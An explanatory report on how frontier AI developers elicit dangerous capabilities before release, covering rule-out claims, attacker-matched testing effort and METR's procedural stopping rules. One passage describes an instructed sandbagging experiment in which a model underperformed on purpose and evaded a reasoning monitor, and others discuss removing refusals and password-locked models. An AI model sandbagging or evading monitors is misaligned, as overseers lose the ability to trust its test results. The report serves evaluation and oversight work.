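# Minimum Standards for Capability Elicitation Before AI Model Release

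## What capability elicitation is and why a low score can mislead

Capability elicitation is the work testers do to make a test show what a trained AI model can do. They rewrite its instructions, give it tools, let it try several times or train it a little further. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, test new models before release for abilities that could cause mass harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into protected computer systems. A low score supports the case for release, but how strongly depends on how hard the testers tried. Several proposals would set a minimum for that effort.

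The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, to measure them at a level relevant to the test's purpose. That level can be below the model's maximum. Someone who wants to know how a customer-service model will perform on an ordinary day should test it under ordinary conditions. A test for dangerous capabilities needs stronger elicitation, because somebody may later work hard to misuse the model. Under-elicitation is testing that produces a lower score than the model could reach with attainable effort.

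### From a threshold to a release decision

The developer first sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which it must add stronger safeguards or withhold the model. It then tests the model on proxy tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives two examples: a model attempts activities that an attack would require, or people attempt a difficult task with the model's help. If the results fall short of the threshold, the developer can make a rule-out claim, which states that its tests show the model is below the threshold.

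Two releases in the first week of September 2026 show both outcomes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, includes a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra does reach the Critical level, and it released the model with stronger protections. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI made a rule-out claim that Astra falls below the lower "High" level.

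Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, contains a rule-out claim about weapons. A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it. The judgement rests on expert opinion as well as scores. Biology experts who worked with the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and Anthropic cited its weak original ideas and its tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. The logic of a rule-out claim is easiest to see when the threshold is a single number, which this one is not.

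### How testers draw out a capability

The easiest way to elicit a capability is through the prompt, the text that the model receives. A tester can ask the model to reason step by step, or put a few solved examples before the question. Small changes in wording can change a score a lot, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on early best practices, which collects the views of the Forum's member companies, recommends several kinds of prompt for each task.

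A model that makes mistakes in long calculations may get them right with a calculator. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists a command line, a programming environment and internet access among the tools worth adding. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A simple scaffold runs the model's code and, if it fails, returns the error message and prompts the model to correct it.

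Testers can also allow repeated attempts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews an experiment in which a model produced 100 answers to each maths problem and a second model picked the most promising. This let a small model beat one that had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task. Many models have a setting for how long they reason before answering. A higher setting costs more and generally raises scores, though the size of the increase varies with the subject.

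Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as solved hacking exercises. It can also remove refusals. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines a test question scores zero on it, even if it knows the answer. Many developers therefore keep a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions without refusing harmful requests.

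### Why a failure proves less than a success

When a model completes a task, the result is a lower bound on its ability, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) put it in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. When it fails, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one common type on CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 benchmark. Another project, Naptime, then put the same model in a better scaffold, and the model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

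Successful results need checking too. A model may have found the answers online or in a file left in the test environment. Testers may also have tuned their prompts on the same questions they later scored, which makes the reported score too high for new questions. The International Network ranks this tuning mistake among the most common and most consequential in elicitation.

A formula makes the asymmetry exact. Let *s* be the score that the developer reports, *C* the score attainable with more effort, and *T* the threshold. The elicitation gap is *C* − *s*, and the developer's margin is *T* − *s*. The rule-out claim holds only if the gap is smaller than the margin:

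*C* − *s* < *T* − *s*

Suppose a model scores 30% and the threshold is 50%, a margin of 20 points. The claim holds if the gap is 10 points, since the model could then reach 40%, but it is false if the gap is 25 points, since the model could then reach 55%. The developer reports 30% in both cases. It knows *s* and *T* but not *C*, and more testing can only raise the lower bound on *C*.

OpenAI's biology tests of Astra show how refusals can lower a score. On 108 questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.4% against a threshold of 54%. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 45.4%, which is still below the threshold. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, the same correction raises the score from 63.3% to 90%, which is above the threshold of 80%. The attainable score probably lies between the raw and corrected figures,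 since a model that answered every question would get some wrong. OpenAI calls these thresholds "indicative" and does not let any one of them decide, and it treats Astra as High in biology in any case. It describes all these results as a lower bound that further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could exceed.

Developers can allow for the gap with a safety buffer, which means acting at a score below the real threshold. With a buffer of 15 points, the developer in the worked example would act at 35%. The model's score of 30% would still pass, and a gap of 25 points would still make the claim false. A buffer of 25 points would have caught it. A buffer works only if it is at least as large as the gap, so a developer who chooses one is implicitly estimating the gap.

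Barnett and Thiergart hold that tests cannot set an upper bound on capability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was as good as it could be. *Safety Cases* (2024), a study of how developers could argue that a system is safe, says an argument from inability can be strong when the margin is large, and gives the example of GPT-2, an early and very weak language model. The two positions are fairly close. No plausible gap in elicitation would have made GPT-2 dangerous, but a gap could plausibly exceed a margin of 8.6 points. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse, where testers need only find what human attackers could draw out, which may be less than the model's full ability. The exception does not cover a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, since it might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

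Such a model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The monitor had caught nearly all of them for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment doesn't show that models sandbag without being told to, and Anthropic reports that its own monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But if monitors miss most instructed sandbagging, their finding none is weak evidence that a model isn't doing it.

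### The 5- to 20-fold estimate

AISI says that, in general, research indicates improvements from elicitation comparable to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, the computation used to train a model. The apparent source is the 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues, who wanted a common unit for techniques that different researchers had tried on different tests. They called it the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, they estimate how much training compute a model without the technique would need to perform as well as a model with it, then divide that by the compute used to train the model with the technique. For example, a model called Toolformer, which was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train and still did worse on those tests, so the gain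 was more than 20.

Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. AISI therefore presents two minimums as a range when it says "between five and twenty". The fine-tuning in the review typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so many people who could never train such a model could afford to fine-tune one.

The estimate was rough when it was new. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results from researchers who had reason to choose tests that made their techniques look good. They had little confidence in any single figure and thought their estimate for step-by-step prompting, a gain of more than 9-fold, was too high. The models date from the period of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and developers have since built some of the techniques into their models. OpenAI now trains its models to reason at length before they answer, so a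 tester in 2026 gets much of the benefit of step-by-step prompting without asking for it. The 5- to 20-fold figure is best read as a finding about the models of 2023. It also can't be used in the formula above, because a multiple of training compute does not convert into points on a particular test.

### Five kinds of standard

If the gap is unknown, a developer can at least describe its elicitation effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the capability is only a claim about "a testing configuration". *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), on the governance of AI hacking tools, asks developers to publish their results as lower bounds and to disclose the test conditions. Disclosure lets outsiders judge the effort, but it does not establish how much is enough. Proposals for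 a minimum standard define that amount in five ways.

Under an attacker-relative standard, testers should try at least as hard as the misuse actors assumed in the risk assessment. The *C* in the formula is then the score those actors could reach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' policies partly on this point. One policy got half marks because it listed suitable methods, including fine-tuning, but did not connect them to what an attacker might do.

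A procedural standard requires testers to follow set steps. The International Network's guide is partly procedural. It suggests that testers explore on a handful of questions, tune their methods on 70 to 80% of the rest, and keep the remainder unseen for the final score, recording every change. An outsider can check these records, but confirming that testers followed the steps doesn't establish whether the steps close the gap between the measured score and what the model can do.

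A state-of-the-art standard requires the best methods known at the time. Davidson and colleagues recommended such a standard in 2023 for tests of dangerous capabilities, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now uses similar wording. The requirement rises as methods improve, so someone has to keep deciding what the best methods are.

An input standard requires testers to spend a certain number of days, use a certain amount of compute or apply a particular method, such as fine-tuning. Any numerical requirement is a fixed minimum. This kind of standard is the easiest to verify but the least reliable guide to *C*, since a team can spend 20 days on a poor scaffold.

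Under an outcome standard, elicitation is adequate if no one else can do much better. To check this, a second team takes the same model and tries to beat the developer's score. If it succeeds by a wide margin, the first effort was inadequate, regardless of how long it took or what procedure the developer followed. If it fails, the developer's score is probably close to what the model can do, unless both teams missed the same thing.

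## Matching the effort a realistic attacker would make

Under the standard of matched attacker effort, testers should work on the model with the skill, money, time and access a realistic attacker would have. If the risk assessment concerns a gang that wants to break into hospital networks, testers should match that gang's resources. The rule-out claim holds if *C* stays below the threshold *T* for every attacker in the assessment. A higher score that only the developer's own engineers could reach does not count against the claim.

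The argument for the standard assumes that misuse risk comes from actors whom a developer can identify by type, such as lone extremists or ransomware gangs, that the developer can estimate their skill, money and access, and that its testers can reproduce what those actors would do with the model. If all three assumptions hold, testers who match the attackers have measured the risk, and further effort is unnecessary.

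This conclusion sets both a minimum and a maximum for testing effort. The minimum needs few assumptions, since a tester who tries less hard than an attacker cannot know what the attacker would achieve. Without the maximum, a developer might hold back a useful model over abilities that no attacker could draw out. But the maximum depends on all three premises, and several common situations make them doubtful.

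The standard also covers only human attackers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for elicitation in which a red team stands in for an adversary who might scaffold or fine-tune the model. It distinguishes this from elicitation meant to bound what a model might do when inputs in ordinary use happen to unlock dangerous behaviour.

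### What the Frontier Model Forum and AISI recommend

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* applies the idea to "maximal capability evaluations", which look for the upper limit of a harmful ability before the developer adds safeguards. Testers may use every available tool, but each test should rest on a specific threat model. The attacker might be someone who abuses an API (the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model), or someone who has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but lacks the compute or data for serious fine-tuning. The Forum advises against assuming an adversary with unlimited resources, so these evaluations measure the most that a particular attacker could get from the model.

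The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) recommends that testers calibrate their effort to what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. An attacker who can get the same help elsewhere has less reason to invest in this model. If a new model is only a small improvement, testers may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate the gains from elicitation, but a large jump in capability calls for new experiments.

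The report also advises testers to sort a model's failures by cause. A bad prompt or a broken tool is easy to fix, so such a failure is weak evidence about risk. Some limitations would stop most attackers but not a particular attacker in favourable conditions. Others reflect a basic lack of ability, and only these are a dependable barrier. The Forum recommends leaving room for better techniques or treating results as valid for a limited time. This advice weakens the ceiling, because it asks developers to allow for more than today's attackers could do. The Forum's members are the developers that would have to do the testing, and its guidance does not specify how much effort they should make.

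AISI uses elicitation to model malicious actors who differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, their expertise in the subject, and their access to compute. Subject expertise affects the prompts an actor writes and the errors they notice in the answers. A chemist who cannot program might therefore get more from a model on some tasks than a programmer with a better scaffold. A single scale from "low-skilled" to "high-skilled" would hide this difference.

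### How well developers can describe an attacker

Most developers have not described their attackers precisely enough for anyone to check whether the elicitation effort matches what those attackers would do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of a weapons or hacking threat actor in the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe none. Others use terms such as "well-resourced" without specifying the resources. The most specific policy is from Magic, a developer of coding models, whose hacking threshold refers to a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in compute.

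Under Microsoft's framework, testers should extrapolate elicitation resources to those available to the relevant threat actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave this approach 75% on its criterion for matching attackers, because it clearly connects elicitation effort to attackers' resources. But the framework could have given more detail on the resources it assumes attackers have. For example, it doesn't specify whether a model should get five attempts at a task or 100.

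Zhang proposes that developers rate each attacker on six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The technical rating then determines which elicitation methods testers use. They might try only prompts that get around refusals for a basic attacker, but would add fine-tuning, systematic prompt optimisation and scaffolds for an expert. If the developer registers the ratings in advance, an auditor can compare them with the test log.

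A general label such as "moderately capable" isn't enough to describe an attacker, because it could apply to two attackers in Zhang's examples who would want different help from a model. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, a shared university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months. The other is a five-person criminal group with good technical skills, between $50,000 and $1 million, and at most a week. The researcher already has the knowledge and would want help with planning, while the group would want the model to fill gaps in its knowledge of a target.

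Past terrorism cases offer some evidence of how much money and time attackers have used. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 fell into Zhang's cost tiers below $50,000. Among 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, a quarter took 20 days or less to plan and a quarter took 286 days or more. The most destructive operations could cost far more. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the sarin programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, cost about $69 million.

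A developer that matched the typical terrorist in these records would fall short of Aum Shinrikyo by a factor of more than 1,000. The choice of attacker therefore determines which part of the risk is covered, and past frequency is a poor guide when rare attackers could do most of the harm. The attackers in these records also worked without capable AI. If a model replaces some of the specialists and time an attack once needed, future attackers would need to spend less than past ones did.

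### A numerical attacker

Computer security researchers already define attackers by numbers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) uses five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024 for its work on AI model theft.

| Level | Typical actors | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| OC1 | Amateur hackers | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
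| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (the Code) describes an attacker that closely resembles OC3. It defines "non-state external threats" as operations comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to EUR 1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. Signatories must account for this attacker when protecting a model against theft. The Code's elicitation rule also requires them to match relevant misuse actors, but it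 specifies no team size, duration or budget.

A developer could borrow the security definition for a test of hacking ability. Suppose "several months" means four months of 21 working days each. Ten people would then work 840 person-days. They would spend much of that time studying the target and keeping their access hidden, so suppose that one-fifth goes into getting the model to perform:

10 people × 84 days × 0.2 = 168 tester-days

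Eight testers could do this in 21 working days.

If each attacker costs €600 a day, wages take €504,000 of the €1 million. Suppose the attackers spend half of the remaining €496,000, or €248,000, on using the model. Zhang lists a price of $3 per million output tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, in April 2026. If we treat a euro as a dollar and ignore the cost of input, the attackers could buy about 83 billion tokens. If testers also cost €600 a day, the whole exercise would cost about €350,000. The attackers could buy fewer tokens from a more expensive model, and the developer could run its own model for less than the public price.

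These results depend heavily on the assumptions. With three months of work and one-tenth of it spent on the model, the requirement falls to 63 tester-days. With six months and half of the work, it rises to 630. If the attackers work for a share of the proceeds and spend the whole million on the model, they can buy 333 billion tokens, four times as many as before. Magic's undergraduate could also buy 333 billion tokens but has only 63 person-days. Two attackers with the same total budget can therefore require very different tests.

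The developer must also decide how to apply the budget to a set of test tasks. If it divides 83 billion tokens equally among 100 tasks, each task gets 830 million. A real attacker stuck on one step could use most of the budget there, so an equal division may understate what the attacker could do. Giving every task the full budget would avoid this but could take up to 100 times as many tokens. A regulator that adopted the numerical definition of an attacker would have to settle these choices too, or developers could meet the same standard with tests of very different strength.

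### Hard cases for the premises

Simple prompts are not enough to match even a lone novice with a chatbot subscription. Testers need to match everything the novice can pick up, including products that large teams of engineers have built. Anyone can use Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding tool, for example. The forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* estimates that Claude Code took at least ten times as many person-hours to build as the scaffolds behind two public trials of AI agents, Vending Bench and the AI Village. The figure is a guess, but the direction is plausible. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that people with few resources can get past refusals, and so recommends testing models with reduced safety restrictions.

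Professional testers are also poor stand-ins for novices because they know too much, and may correct a mistake without noticing that a beginner would have followed it. Developers can recruit beginners instead. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. Such trials test people who have a novice attacker's level of knowledge, but the results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they receive.

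A developer should estimate the resources of someone who steals its weights based on the same level of security it assumes elsewhere in its risk assessment. In RAND's framework, security at level 3 can likely stop OC3 attackers, including insiders, so someone who steals a model from a developer at that level probably has OC4 resources, meaning about 100 people, a year and $10 million. The Forum's example of a thief without much compute fits a developer with weaker security, or a case in which a stronger thief passes the weights on.

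Testers cannot reproduce the most capable attackers. Operations in RAND's top category, OC5, involve 1,000 people, some with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. According to Zhang, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer can still test against weaker attackers, but passing that test would not rule out that the model could help a state.

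Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and fine-tune it out of the developer's sight. In Zhang's price examples, a dedicated cluster of chips for fine-tuning costs between $50,000 and $1 million, and large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs between $1 million and $10 million. A wealthy criminal group could afford either. The developer therefore has to consider the strongest attacker likely to want the model at any time while copies remain in use, rather than the typical downloader.

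Attackers can also benefit from each other's work. Suppose a model has a million users and each has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a method that raises its score above the threshold. If *p* is that chance and *N* is the number of users, and each tries independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With these numbers, the chance that at least one user finds the method is 63%, and with five million users it is over 99%. A test team that made 1,000 equally good attempts would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. The user who finds it need not be malicious. A researcher might publish a better scaffold for ordinary work, and an attacker could then copy it. Every attacker in the risk assessment could use the result, even though none of them would have matched the users' combined effort.

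The calculation probably exaggerates the danger. Many users repeat the same ideas, so their attempts are not independent, and most never try anything close to a dangerous task. Expert testers should also have a better chance per attempt than ordinary users. A developer that controls access can watch for a new method and block it. Still, the example shows why testers should start with the best methods the public has found, even when their assumed attacker could not have invented them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an attacker may combine models, using one to generate ideas and another to work out the details. Testing either model alone could miss what the two can do together.

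### When better tools arrive after release

Even a perfect match describes attackers only on the day of the test. Suppose the relevant attackers could reach 38% at release, the threshold is 50%, and better public tools add two percentage points a month. The rule-out claim then expires after six months. If *g* is the monthly gain, the claim lasts for:

(*T* − *C*) / *g* months

Each extra point of margin adds 1/*g* months. Nobody knows *g* in advance, and progress may come in jumps, so a developer needs a way to notice when its estimate is wrong. The Frontier Model Forum observes that techniques often improve rapidly just after a new model comes out, and suggests that developers specify in advance when they will reassess the model.

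The Code requires signatories to include a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and for improvements in capability after the assessment, but it does not set the margin's size. Signatories must also update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for release no longer holds, for example because of new tools, more compute during use, or major advances in testing methods. For its most capable models on the market, a developer must send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed.

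A safety margin matters most for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them. If a better scaffold then makes the model dangerous, the developer can re-test it and warn people, but cannot restrict access as it could with a closed model.

Anthropic has changed its testing commitments several times. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for severe risks, required tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on a later version, reports that the company lengthened this interval to six months. It argues that the new wording, a promise to "routinely" check whether a full assessment was due, is weaker than a commitment to test at least every six months. Under that version, Anthropic also asked whether a model would stay below the thresholds without what it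 called "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". In February, Anthropic (2026) replaced these rules with version 3.0 of the policy. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the new version introduced reports on capabilities and threats every three to six months.

A developer's promise to re-test its models or publish regular reports does not show that it has tested an old model with new tools. It is unclear whether any developer has yet re-tested a released model because new tools had become available. A company that releases a new model every few months will test it with current methods, but customers may keep using an older model whose rule-out claim rests on the tools available when it was released.

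## Defining adequacy by a procedure and a stopping rule

To match an attacker, testers must estimate what strangers could do. A procedural standard replaces that estimate with a list of steps that testers can carry out and record. Their effort is adequate once they have followed the steps and reached a stated stopping point, whatever score the model gets.

METR (2024), an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, published guidelines of this kind in March 2024. It designed them for tests of whether a model could act dangerously on its own, but hoped they would help with any test that depends on a model's capabilities. The aim is a score that reflects what the model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Testers cannot try every improvement that users, thieves or the developer's own staff might make later, so METR recommends that they do a moderate amount of work,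 study how the model still fails, and correct the failures that a little more work would have removed. The corrections also make it harder for a developer to game the test by training a model to fail the particular tasks used. In the podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (AXRP, 2024), METR's Barnes contrasts such a protocol with an ordinary benchmark, which is usually just a data set.

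### From basic elicitation to the stopping rule

Testers first fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and work through long tasks, then put it in the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the scaffold must let the model reason step by step, run commands and see the output, and keep track of tasks too long for its context window. METR supplies simple scaffolds but expects developers to have significantly better ones. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, testers should run them all and use the best, or justify the ones they picked. The model should not be noticeably worse than earlier generations at basics such as following instructions.

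Testers then read the failed runs and sort them into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability, and a small fix removes it on almost any set of tasks. Examples include refusals and bugs that cut off the task instructions. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A tradeoff is easy to fix for the task at hand, but the fix may cause problems on other tasks.

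The same symptom can fall into any of these classes. Suppose three agents fail a task that has a token budget, a limit on how much text they may read and write. The first submits its answer unchecked with most of the budget left. This failure is spurious, because the scaffold can show the agent how much remains and remind it to check. The second checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, which is a tradeoff, since less checking would worsen its performance elsewhere. The third sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how much budget its plans will need, which METR counts as a real failure.

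Testers start repairs on a development set, a group of tasks set aside for practice. In each round, they identify the most important causes of failure and try to remove them through training or a better scaffold. They can also "patch over" a failure by correcting it by hand. They may stop once they have fixed or patched every spurious failure and addressed every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after addressing the top five causes.

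To "address" a real failure, testers need only make a good-faith attempt to fix it. The limit of five causes keeps the work manageable, since a team might never finish if every repair exposed another problem. But new types of failure can also be a sign that the agent is getting further into its tasks, in which case more work could well raise the score. The limit is the same however many failures each cause explains. Suppose 50 failures remain on the development set after the spurious ones are removed. If five causes account for 45 of them, the testers leave 5 unaddressed, but if 25 causes account for two each, they leave 40.

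The agent next attempts a separate test set. Testers repair spurious failures here too. They can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the failure and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. They count real failures as failures. Testers can either treat tradeoffs as spurious or work on them beforehand, on the development set, and count any that remain as real.

### How sorting changes a score

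Suppose an agent attempts 50 test tasks once each, succeeds on 10 and fails on 40. The capability threshold is 50%. The testers classify 12 of the failed runs as spurious: five refusals, four crashes of the test environment and three cases in which the agent gave up early. They classify another 8 as tradeoffs and the remaining 20 as real. When they fix the 12 spurious failures and rerun those tasks, the agent succeeds on 7 of them.

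| Treatment of the 40 failed runs | Successes out of 50 | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| No repair | 10 | 20% |
| Rerun the 12 spurious failures | 17 | 34% |
| Count the 12 spurious failures as successes | 22 | 44% |
| Count the 12 spurious failures and 8 tradeoffs as successes | 30 | 60% |

METR's guidelines allow every treatment in the table except the first. Two teams could therefore read the same transcripts, classify every run the same way, and still disagree about whether the model is below the threshold.

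Counting failures as successes is the most cautious option, and it saves the work of rerunning them. A developer could start there and make a rule-out claim if the score stayed below the threshold. Here the score reaches 60%, so the developer must rerun the 20 doubtful tasks to find out how many the agent can do.

### Red flags and the declaration

METR also lists signs that a test has gone wrong. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated attempts at one task may be crashing, guessing or reading ambiguous instructions in different ways. Success should be close to certain on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. Frequent failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, while occasional success on very hard ones may mean a lucky guess is enough. If the score drops significantly after testers exclude or rerun some tasks, METR treats this as evidence that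 the testers are gaming the evaluation.

Testers should also try the procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, and check that the score is reasonable. METR suggests a harder check with a "password-locked" model, which is trained to act less capable unless given a password. If the procedure works as intended, the lock should not change the final score. This check is directly relevant to sandbagging, but METR does not firmly require it.

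At the end, the testers write a report that explains each run in which the agent fell short and discusses any red flags. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe their safety margin covers the gains that more elicitation, scale and time could bring.

METR reads the first part narrowly. The testers declare only that no known approach would predictably produce large gains. METR notes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce such gains within a week, and the testers do not have to rule this out. The declaration can therefore be honest even if the elicitation gap is large. But it commits the testers to a prediction, which a second team can test by trying to beat the score. METR also suggests comparing the testers' projections with what agents later achieve.

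### What METR has learned since 2024

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. It also had not shown by experiment that the three classes of failure are natural groups or that they respond to repair as it expected.

METR's *autonomy evals guide*, which combines the guidelines with test tasks and software, is still at version 0.1. In the guide, METR says it hopes a small, experienced team with a working setup could complete the elicitation within a month, but warns that finding and correcting failures during the test may take a lot of labour.

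The guide also includes METR's research on how much elicitation improves an agent, which testers could use to choose a safety margin. METR says the research supports only "very approximate" estimates. The measured effect may be too large, because METR may have chosen tasks that happened to suit the best GPT-4 agents. But METR also thinks others could probably improve agents significantly more than it did, especially with access to a model's weights. A margin based on this research is therefore quite uncertain.

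Later in 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1 models and could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Under METR's stopping rule, this was a reason to continue, but its access to the models had ended. A stopping rule is only useful as a minimum standard if testers have enough time to satisfy it, or if they say plainly that they did not satisfy it.

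### Later guidance from governments

AISI developed its own checklist to make elicitation experiments more consistent across its teams. Researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The checklist also covers "egregious failures", which resemble METR's spurious failures. AISI also asks researchers to try every prompt technique that could improve performance, but this defines a stopping point only if they agree on which techniques to try. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* similarly tells developers to read transcripts, find out how common spurious failures are and fix them.

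The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the initial public draft of its AI 800-2 guidance on 30 January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. NIST invited comments until 31 March and asked readers which practices were already established and which were still emerging. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to this initial draft in its own guide. On 24 November, NIST opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with a task. The International Network refers testers to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*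 for advice on designing them.

The Network builds on NIST's draft, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation". It distinguishes scoring answers from producing them. Testers should score every model by the same criteria, but they may need different prompts to bring out the best in each. Using one prompt for all models would make the tests look fair but could under-elicit some of them.

The Network's most specific advice is to split the test questions three ways, with 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. Testers record the reason for each change, its effect on the results, and the settings they rejected.

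The final questions must be separate from those used to choose the prompt, because picking the best score favors lucky results. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 40% with each prompt. Each score will typically differ from 40% by about 7 percentage points by chance. If the 20 scores vary independently, the best will be about 53% on average, even though no prompt is better than another. On new questions, the winning prompt would score about 40%. The inflation is smaller in practice because the same questions tend to be hard whatever the prompt.

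Overfitting means tuning a method so closely to one set of questions that it works less well on others. Besides inflating scores, it can hide a capability, because a scaffold full of special rules for the development tasks may hinder the agent on the test set. METR therefore treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning sign, and suggests also running a less closely fitted agent on the test set.

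Keeping questions back has a price. With *n* questions and a score of *p*, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the score, is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If testers keep 25 of 100 questions for the final score and the model gets 40% of them right, the standard error is 9.8 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 21% to 59%, with a threshold of 50% well inside it. The same score on all 100 questions would give an interval from about 30% to just under 50%. A team with few questions may therefore follow the split correctly and still get a result too imprecise for a rule-out claim. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, notes that the number of questions in each set matters more, and recommends that testers calculate in advance how many questions they need.

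Its rules for the final set are stricter than METR's. Testers should not look at these questions during tuning, though they may rerun part of the evaluation if they discover a problem. In the worked example, they could clearly rerun the four tasks that crashed, but it is less clear that they could change the prompt and rerun the five that the model refused. If they could not, the reported score would include failures that METR would have corrected.

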